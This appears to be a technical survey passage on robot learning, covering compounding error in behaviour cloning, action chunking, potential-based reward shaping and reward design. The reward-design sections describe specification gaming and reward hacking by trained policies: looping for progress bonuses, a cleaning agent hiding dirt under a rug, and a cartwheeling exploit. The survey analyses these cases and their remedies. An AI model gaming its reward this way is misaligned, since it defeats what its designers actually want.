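One remedy is to collect data where the policy actually goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), starts by training a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Training starts again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. For a policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues proved that

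$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of five points, the limit in the example falls from 250 to 2.5. If a mistake can't be undone, like dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. The two values of ε also measure different things, since one is for the expert's states and the other is for the states the policy itself reaches, where it may make more errors.

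In theory, the number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, which would be thousands here. In practice, far fewer can be enough, as the few short rounds of corrections to Allshire and colleagues' policy showed.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned whether the quadratic growth is inevitable without corrections. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a whole attempt, this loss limits the chance that the policy deviates from the expert anywhere in the attempt. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the expected shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

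$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than its square.

Corrections cannot improve on this in the worst case without further assumptions about the policies. The result assumes that the candidates include the expert's exact policy and that the same network handles every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. Foster and colleagues still think corrections probably help in practice, and say existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

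### Exponential growth in a stable system

These results do not carry over to most robots, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). Both guarantees require the policy to match the expert's exact action most of the time. With continuous movements, a policy can stay very close to the expert's action everywhere without ever matching it exactly. Its success then depends on whether the robot and the policy together shrink the small remaining errors or amplify them.

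Simchowitz and colleagues study a setting that looks easy. The physical system is exponentially stable, meaning that if two copies start in different states and receive the same commands, the gap between them shrinks by a fixed factor per step, up to a constant. It is also stable when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner receives $n$ recordings of the expert but does not know the system's equations and cannot practise on it.

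They proved that there are families of such problems in which a policy can learn to match the expert on the expert's own states, with an error $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family gives an error in use of at least

$$C \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how strongly the policy reacts to a change in state and $M$ limits how abruptly that reaction can vary. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, although the second term caps the total. The 1.05 comes from the systems built for the proof, and nobody measured it on a robot.

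A simple policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error is one example. The theorem covers any training method that uses only recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include rewards.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Near the target, the demonstrations in both systems follow the same line, with the same expert movements. The systems differ only in how they respond to a sideways displacement, which the demonstrations there never show. The policy must still respond to such a displacement, with some strength $a$. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the displacement by $1.2 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.95$ in the second. The displacement shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and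 1, and the two multipliers are always 2.15 apart, so it cannot shrink in both systems. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, gives multipliers of 1.075 and −1.075. At that rate, a displacement of one millimetre would grow to about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

The first millimetre of error comes from another part of the task, where the expert follows a curve that the policy can only approximate. Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not reproduce the demonstrations. Copying the expert along the line cancels the interaction that kept the first system stable.

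Richer policies can avoid this problem. A policy with memory can use the system's response to its first correction to identify which system it is in. One that chooses at random between two opposite corrections will soon find the right one, and one that is not smooth can respond differently at different distances. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the success of diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually refining random noise.

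In tests on the hard system, the error of ordinary cloning rose during training when the policy controlled the system, even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random movements did better than the policies trained by any of the methods tested, because the system's own stability kept the random errors from accumulating.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if a system has enough dimensions and is unstable without the expert, as a balancing robot would be, the error can double at every step, whatever the policy or training method. Better data can still help, because the error of plain cloning grows at most in proportion to the number of steps $T$ if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

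### Carrying out movements in chunks

Large models output movements in chunks partly because the models are slow, but chunks can also limit compounding error. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that in a stable system, if the chunks are long enough, a policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the recordings, however long the task. The policy cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system's stability has time to shrink them.

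The guarantee holds only if the robot carries out the whole chunk, or at least a long enough part of it. Predicting ten movements and using only the first is not enough. The policy must also be stable in some model of the system, though that model can be wrong.

Many robot arms are stable in the required sense because they have a fast built-in controller. When a policy outputs target positions for the hand, the controller pulls the arm toward each target, and old errors fade. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate on a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, but chunking severely hurt performance on a simulated running robot without one. The guarantee for chunked cloning therefore often depends on a controller that was conventionally engineered rather than trained.

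*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested how often errors shrink on twelve simulated tasks. Goyal altered one movement slightly, let the robot continue with the planned movements, and tracked the gap from the unaltered run, usually for 24 steps. A change counted only if it was statistically clear and fast enough to double or halve the gap over that time. By that standard, errors shrank in at most 5.5% of states on any task and grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. The rest were unresolved, mostly because the gap changed too slowly. Growth usually came in the first few steps and then levelled off, which fits neither a system that shrinks every error at a constant rate nor one in which errors grow exponentially without end.

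In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation for why chunks work. A robot executing a chunk acts on an older camera image, from before it had drifted as far, so the image looks more like the training data. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new movement at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that reacted to each new image succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%.

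Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in smooth, predictable systems, a policy reacting at every step can multiply its error by about $2^T$ over $T$ steps. If the policy acts in chunks or with a delay of $k$ steps, the limit is about $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided it can accurately predict the expert's movements that far ahead. For $T = 20$ and $k = 10$, the limit is about 121, compared with about a million for the policy that reacts at every step.

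Delay explained only part of the advantage of chunked policies. On the tool-hanging task, policies that reacted at every step succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed policies 51.6% and chunked policies 75.2%. A chunked policy used with a randomly chosen delay at each step succeeded 71.8% of the time. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, a group of models that predict better together than alone, because it has learned to predict each movement from several different earlier images.

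Zhang and colleagues and Lazzati and colleagues agree that a cloned policy often does worse when it reacts to every new image, whereas control engineers usually expect more frequent feedback to make a machine more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of reacting less often to the pause in feedback, while Lazzati and colleagues attribute it to the older images. Goyal's measurements also support the shared finding, since letting the policy choose again at every step rarely made a growing error shrink.

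### Adding noise while recording

Zhang and colleagues also showed that one round of data collection can be enough, even for systems that are unstable without the expert. In some of the demonstrations, the computer adds a small random push to each movement before the robot carries it out. The expert sees the displacement and corrects it, and the log stores the movement the expert intended. These recordings contain many recoveries, mostly in the directions where the system amplifies errors fastest, because the pushes carry the robot in those directions.

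Noise is added to only some of the demonstrations. In the main theorem, half of them are clean, and the policy's squared error in use grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. With only noisy demonstrations, the robot's average path shifts slightly, and the policy gets too little training data from the noise-free path. Results also depend on whether the log stores the intended movements or the movements with noise included. On the simulated running robot, training on the noisy movements was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones worked about as well as DAgger, without repeatedly querying an expert.

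Those experts were trained programs, which respond instantly and consistently, while a person steering an arm by remote control may not. The theorem also assumes that the system and the expert are smooth, but forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random pushes may be unsuitable for very dexterous work, such as putting the cap on a pen.

### No signal that one demonstration was better

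All of these bounds compare the copy with the expert, and the theorems hold even if the expert is not good at the task. A policy that copied without error would do only as well as its demonstrator, so a perfect copy of a slow teleoperated recording would be just as slow.

Behaviour cloning can give more weight to the worse demonstration. Suppose one operator puts the cube in the bin in 8 seconds, and another drops it, picks it up again and finishes in 20 seconds. At 20 steps a second, the first recording has 160 steps and the second has 400. The loss averages over steps, so the second recording gets about 71% of the weight.

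The loss also does not distinguish useful habits from useless ones. In recordings of people opening a drawer, Lazzati and colleagues found that operators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy without memory cannot reproduce the pause, because the image barely changes while the operator waits. Chunked and delayed policies can, and this helped them complete the task. The pause may have let the operator make sure of the grip, or it may have been hesitation, but a policy that copies the operator perfectly would include it either way.

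Corrections do not remove this limit, because they too record only what the expert would do. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that earlier interactive methods neither needed nor benefited from information about the cost of actions, and propose a method that uses it. But information about cost does not prevent compounding error in methods that learn only from recordings, because the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues holds even if those methods know the cost function.

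The limit stops applying once someone identifies the good examples. The simplest way is to discard failed attempts, as *MolmoB0T*'s software does. Quality scores, like those in *π0.7*'s training data, provide more information. A policy can also beat its demonstrators without scores if their errors are random, because training on squared error averages the errors out. This doesn't work when demonstrators use different methods. If half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it.

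Practice provides a preference signal, meaning information about which movements are better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, first trained a large model on demonstrations and then let it practise on real robots. Each movement in this training has an "advantage", an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. When Wang and colleagues also applied the usual advantage calculation to the demonstrations, training broke down within 1,000 updates. They instead gave every demonstrated movement an advantage of 1, which amounts to copying it. The demonstrations kept the policy stable, and the preference signal came only from the robot's own attempts. Practice raised success rates by up to 15 percentage points.

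### Large models and varied data

These worst-case theorems are hard to apply to a vision-language-action model trained on thousands of hours of recordings. Each lower bound proves that some system in a family causes problems, but not how common such systems are. The theorem about stable systems also covers only simple policies, whereas most large models execute movements in chunks or use randomness that varies with the situation. Its proof needs demonstrations that look the same in two different systems, but varied recordings with slips and recoveries might look different in each.

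Simchowitz and colleagues' positive result suggests that plain cloning could be safe if the data had enough variety in the physical states around the expert's path at each step. Engineers cannot measure that variety by counting hours or kitchens. A dataset could cover 500 kitchens and never show a gripper two centimetres to the side of a handle.

Goyal tested GR00T N1.5, a model trained on many tasks, on four simulated kitchen tasks. Errors rarely shrank, even when the model chose a new movement at every step. This is some evidence that broad training does not automatically teach a policy to recover from errors, but the test used small, single errors and did not compare models trained on different amounts of data. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open exactly when richer policies avoid exponential error growth, and what a robot gains from practice when its movements are continuous.

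## What theory shows about reward functions

A robot can learn from practice which actions are better than others, information that demonstrations lack, but only after someone has written a reward function. Since the 1990s, theorists have worked out which hints a designer can add to that function without changing the best behaviour, and how rarely an imperfect reward is safe to maximise.

### The reward design problem

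Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem a formal statement. A designer has a learning program $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, and a range of environments $E$ in which the program has to do well. Training with a candidate $r$ produces a history $h$, which is everything the program sensed and did, and a metric $M$ scores that history. The best reward function is

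$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim A(r),\,E}\big[M(h)\big]$$

The optimal reward function is the candidate whose training scores best on the metric $M$, averaged over environments and random variation between runs. Singh and colleagues scored the learner's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, because they wanted to explain how evolution could have produced animals' rewards. A roboticist usually scores only the finished policy, using the task metric as $M$.

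The formula does not require $r^*$ to equal the metric, or even to resemble it. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature that lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The metric is the number of steps on which the creature is not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for one step and fails if the creature is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. Thirst does not directly affect the metric, so drinking helps only by allowing the creature to eat.

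The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The most obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 for a step spent hungry and not thirsty. The 0.04 difference is in effect a penalty for thirst, and every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the creature kept its thirst low but ate little.

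Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the penalty helps because the learner is limited. A learner with unlimited practice and computing power would find the best policy from the metric alone, and no other reward could improve on that. Robots get nowhere near unlimited practice, and their designers cannot run 3,240 trainings to find the right size for one penalty.

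### Why speed and fidelity pull apart

The cube's sparse reward matches the task metric, but both score all failures the same. To learn from failed attempts, a robot needs a reward that scores some failures above others. The designer has to invent that ranking, and training will then optimize the robot's behavior for it, either alongside success or instead of success.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes two extremes in reward design: rewards that are easy to optimise but match the task poorly, and rewards that match the task but give too little guidance.

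A few proofs show that hints speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews them, including one by Laud and DeJong (2003) based on the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the total number of possible states. In the cube task, a bonus for approaching the cube shortens the horizon from several hundred movements under a sparse reward to about one.

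### How a progress bonus goes wrong

Suppose a robot arm starts two steps from its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward the goal, sets no penalty for moving away, and uses a discount factor γ of 0.99.

An arm that goes straight to the goal collects 1 on its first step and 1 + 10 on its second:

$$1 + 0.99 \times 11 \approx 11.9$$

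An arm that moves one step nearer, backs off, and moves nearer again, forever, collects 1 on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

The loop earns more than four times as much reward as finishing. Knox explains the mistake in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* by working out what the return measures. A bonus for each step toward the goal makes the return a count of those steps, so training searches for a policy that takes as many of them as possible. If the robot instead receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, and training searches for the fastest route.

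In a classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

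An obvious fix is to subtract 1 from the reward for each step away. In the arm example, looping then earns 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …, or about 0.50, which is much less than the arm earns by finishing. But the bonus and penalty together add 1.99 to the return of an arm that finishes, 0.50 to one that loops and nothing to one that stays still, so they still rank behaviours in a way the designer did not choose.

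### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that has no such effect. The designer gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

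$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the attempt can go on forever and the potentials are bounded, the term with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started.

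In the arm example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The bonuses are then:

| Movement | Bonus |
|---|---|
| From distance 2 to distance 1 | 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 |
| From distance 1 to the goal | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From distance 1 back to distance 2 | 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98 |
| Staying at distance 2 | 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 |

The direct route gains 1.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 2. Each round of the loop gains 1.01 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0398, and these gains, discounted, also add up to 2. Even an arm that never moves gains 0.02 a step, which again adds up to 2 after discounting. Finishing also brings the reward of 10, worth 9.9 after discounting, so the direct route totals 11.9 and the other two behaviours total 2 each. The arm gets an immediate signal for each step in the right direction, but this signal doesn't give any behaviour a higher total than another.

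The same holds for each single decision. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the highest return the robot can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof that the value with the bonus is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

In any state, the shaping bonus lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. It also lowers the value of every policy by that amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

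Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term of another form can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Staged rewards like robosuite's may still suit the tasks they were written for, but they have no general guarantee of preserving the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

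Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best, but Knox points out that adding the same number to every step's reward can change it unless all attempts from a given state last equally long. In the arm example without shaping, if each step gave an extra 0.2, an arm that never finishes would receive a total reward of 20, while one that finishes would receive about 10.3.

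### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is each state's optimal value, the highest return the robot can get from that state. In the arm example, this is 10 at distance 1 and 9.9 at distance 2. With these potentials, every correct movement, including the final one, has a total reward of 0, while a step back from distance 1 has an immediate total reward of about -0.2. The arm would then need only the immediate reward to choose each movement, but a designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task.

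Designers therefore have to estimate, as Ng and colleagues did on a grid where each step cost 1 point and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the steps still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. For a version where the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they based the potential on the number of subgoals completed. If the whole task takes about 100 steps, each completed subgoal raises that potential by 20.

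For a robot arm, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest basing the bonus on minus the distance to the target object. This is reasonable on an open table but poor if the target is on the far side of a bin wall. The arm would at first be penalized for lifting over the rim, and would earn most of its early bonus by pressing against the wall. The best policy is still unchanged, as the theorem states, but the arm may take longer to find it than it would with no bonus.

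For simple learners that keep a table of values, a potential only supplies a first guess. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the bonus or starts with the potentials already in its table. Enough experience will therefore correct the errors a poor potential introduces.

The guess can also improve during training. Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes from step to step, provided that each bonus uses the old potential for the state the robot leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Many training programs store and reuse old attempts. If such a program later recomputes only one half of a stored bonus with a newer potential, the terms stop cancelling and the guarantee no longer holds.

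### Endings and wrong base rewards

The cancellation leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which does not vanish when an attempt ends after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a designer sets the potential to 20 while the arm holds the cube over the bin and to 0 otherwise, including after the cube drops in, and each attempt stops after 50 steps. An arm that holds the cube over the bin until time runs out keeps a bonus of 0.99⁵⁰ × 20, or about 12.1, while an arm that lets go earns at most the 10 points for success.

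The standard remedy, according to Bahrpeyma, is to set the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends. The last step of holding the cube then subtracts 20 points, which cancels what the arm gained earlier. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an arm that crashes two steps from the goal and ends the attempt receives a bonus of 2 on that step. The bonus can look wrong, but without it the total would differ between attempts and the guarantee would no longer hold. Any penalty for crashing belongs in the base reward.

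Shaping also preserves any flaws in the base reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulated room with four patches of dirt, a disposal bin and a rug that could hide dirt from the sensor. The base reward depended on how many squares the sensor read as clean. Osei added a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt and, after picking it up, for approaching the bin. After 500 attempts, the policy had delivered no dirt to the bin. The bonus had helped it reach the dirt, which it then hid with the rug. Its sensor score was 23, compared with 24 for a policy written by hand to hide dirt.

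Osei then changed the reward to penalize covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and mixed in recordings of honest cleaning. The hiding stopped only after this change to the reward. The new policy never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches. The experiment used one room layout and one final policy per method, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how often it happens.

### When a reward can be hacked

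Designers who write a wrong base reward rarely know it, so it would help to have a test for whether an imperfect reward is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed one. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what training uses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under the two. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

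$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If this is not possible for any pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small differences in the rooms' values can also matter. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because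 it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, which the owner values more.

These safe cases depend on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a robot may use any policy, including those that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same holds when the comparison is limited to policies that already do well on the proxy. For any finite set of policies, however, a less trivial unhackable pair always exists.

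To see why randomness makes such a difference, suppose an attempt with the cube can end in three ways:

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cube in the bin | 1 | 1 |
| Cube held above the bin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cube on the floor | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is safe for policies that always produce the same outcome, since it only breaks a tie between two failures. When outcomes vary, it can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that always holds the cube above the bin scores 0.5 on the proxy but never succeeds, while one that gets the cube in 40% of the time and otherwise drops it scores only 0.4. A real gripper slips often enough to produce such mixed results even when no one intends them.

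The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, N_\pi(s,a)$$

where $N_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action $a$ in state $s$. With random policies allowed, the possible visit counts fill a continuous region. If two sets of rewards rank policies even slightly differently, some small change in the visit counts will raise one sum and lower the other.

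By this standard, almost every hand-written robot reward is hackable. Potential-based shaping is an exception. It shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the shaped reward is unhackable, but only relative to the base reward it is added to.

A hackable reward may cause no trouble in practice. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues call the definition conservative for that reason. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that it is too restrictive to be useful. They start from a base policy, such as a system's current behaviour, and count a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on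 the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

The progress bonus fits this description well. In an operator's recordings, movements towards the cube usually come before a success, so a bonus for approaching looks like a good proxy. The recordings don't include an arm rocking back and forth, and the correlation fails once the policy learns to do that. If the cloned policy succeeded 60% of the time, the reward has been hacked under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition when the trained policy only rocks back and forth, but not when it succeeds 70% of the time, even if 95% was possible.

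Using this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues derived a remedy, which is to subtract from the proxy a penalty for visiting a different mix of states and actions from the base policy. They proved that maximising this penalised proxy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. The penalty must be larger when the correlation is weaker. The method did better than training on the proxy alone in simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model. For robots, a policy cloned from demonstrations could serve as the base. The designer would still have to guess the penalty's size, because it depends on the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody has written down. A large penalty would also keep the robot's behaviour close to the demonstrations.

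*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the looser definition to prove a guarantee for its method of correcting rewards. Because "hackable" now has two meanings, a proof that a reward is not hackable may show only that the trained policy will be no worse than the one the designer started with.

### Trade-offs hidden in weights

Most robot rewards are weighted sums of terms for success, speed, smoothness, force and so on. The weights determine how much gain in one thing the designer cares about makes up for a loss in another, but few designers work out these amounts.

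In Knox's driving example, reaching the destination scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores −50, which seems like the right order. A policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked scores. The two tie when one drive in six ends in a crash, so if the only alternative is staying parked, training favors driving at any crash rate below that. Most people would not accept so high a crash rate, and the threshold is not obvious from the three scores.

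Published reward functions have the same problem. One in Knox's sample, for crossing junctions, gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per step. Ignoring the per-step penalty, a car that crashes once in eleven crossings scores the same as one that never sets off. Another function gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed cancel out a collision. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the drive that crashed a higher score.

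Knox's remedy is to find the probability at which two outcomes score equally and convert it into a familiar unit, such as kilometres driven per collision, so that a designer can compare it with the rate for human drivers. A similar check would work for a robot arm that handles glasses, using the number it may break per hour saved.

Weights are also hard to interpret because they do not show how many times the robot will receive each term. Over robosuite's 1,000 steps, a bonus of 0.05 per step for smooth movement adds up to 50 without discounting, compared with 10 for success, and an arm can collect all 50 by keeping still.

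### How discounting changes the best behaviour

Knox lists discounting as a separate cause of mismatch between rewards and intentions. In the example of the arm with the faulty progress bonus, looping earns 50.3 and finishing earns 11.9 when the discount factor is 0.99. With a factor of 0.9, looping earns about 5.3 and finishing earns 10.9. The best behaviour switches at a factor of about 0.955, even though the reward function stays the same. Designers raise the discount factor for longer tasks, which can make a previously harmless bonus harmful.

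Even a sparse reward can be a hackable proxy when the task metric is the success rate. With a discount factor of 0.99 at 20 steps a second, a hasty policy that succeeds in half its attempts, always in five seconds, has an average return of about 0.18. A careful policy that always succeeds but takes ten seconds has a return of 0.13, so training favours the hasty one. Raising the factor to 0.999 reverses the order, with 0.45 for the hasty policy and 0.82 for the careful one, but it is harder to determine which movement earned a reward that is further in the future.

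### Optimal policies and trained policies

Almost all of these results concern the optimal policy for a reward, which no training run on a physical robot is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee for potential-based shaping extends to nearly optimal policies, but a half-trained policy may be far from optimal. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can lead to very different behaviour after a week of training, which is why designers use shaping.

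In theory, adding a constant to every potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, adding 100 lowers the reward at every step by 1. Yet Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which such shifts measurably changed how well shaping worked for neural networks. Wiewiora's result does not settle the matter, because it covers learners that store values in a table, not large networks whose estimates for different states affect one another.

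Incomplete training can also hide a bad reward. An arm with the faulty progress bonus might reach the goal early in training, keep doing so and never discover the loop. Skalse and colleagues chose their strict definition partly because nobody can predict what a training method will find. They mention a case in which a better search found a cartwheeling policy for a simulated running robot. The policy scored far above all earlier ones and broke the simulator. A reward that produces good behaviour with one training program may therefore fail with a stronger one.

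Singh and colleagues' formula allows for this because it includes the learning program $A$ along with the reward. The best reward for one program and amount of practice may not be the best for another, so a designer can find the best one only by training policies and measuring their performance, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* does with a simulated walking robot.

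## Simulation experiments with hand-written rewards

Reward engineering is the search for a good reward function. An engineer lists some terms, gives each a weight, trains a policy, watches the robot move and changes the list. A simulator makes it practical to repeat this many times, and researchers can change one term while keeping everything else fixed. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, report that controllers for legged robots often need ten or more terms, and that tuning them often takes several months. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) counts 72 terms over the training of three skills, and calls the tuning "relatively streamlined" because only 24 of them varied between skills.

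### A walking reward, term by term

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg, to walk at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. The policy sets the leg joints 100 times a second, and the reward for each step is a weighted sum of 12 terms. Several of them use the function

$$\phi(e, w) = \exp(-w\,e^2)$$

which is 1 when the error $e$ is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. A larger $w$ makes it shrink faster.

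| Term | Score at each step | Weight | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | φ(error, 10) | 1.2 | Ignoring the commanded speed |
| Turning speed | φ(error, 10) | 1.1 | Ignoring the commanded turn |
| Foot schedule | Share of feet on or off the ground as planned | 1.2 | Standing still, hopping |
| Foot air time | Seconds in the air before contact, up to 0.5 | 1.0 | Shuffling |
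| Foot height | 1 for a swinging foot within 1 cm of the 3 cm target | 1.0 | Dragging the feet |
| Foot sliding | Square root of the speed of a foot on the ground | −0.05 | Skating |
| Foot force | Newtons above 50 | −0.01 | Stamping |
| Upright body | Average of φ(tilt, 10) and φ(gravity direction, 20) | 1.0 | Leaning |
| Body height | φ(distance from 45 cm, 100) | 0.2 | Crouching |
| Leg posture | φ(sideways and twisting joint angles, 100) | 0.5 | Splayed or turned-in legs |
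| Self-collision | 1 for each collision | −1.0 | Legs hitting each other |
| Smoothness | Formula below | −0.002 | Jerky movement |

The smoothness term compares the policy's latest output $a_t$ with the two before it:

$$\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|^2+\|a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\|^2+0.05\,\|a_t\|$$

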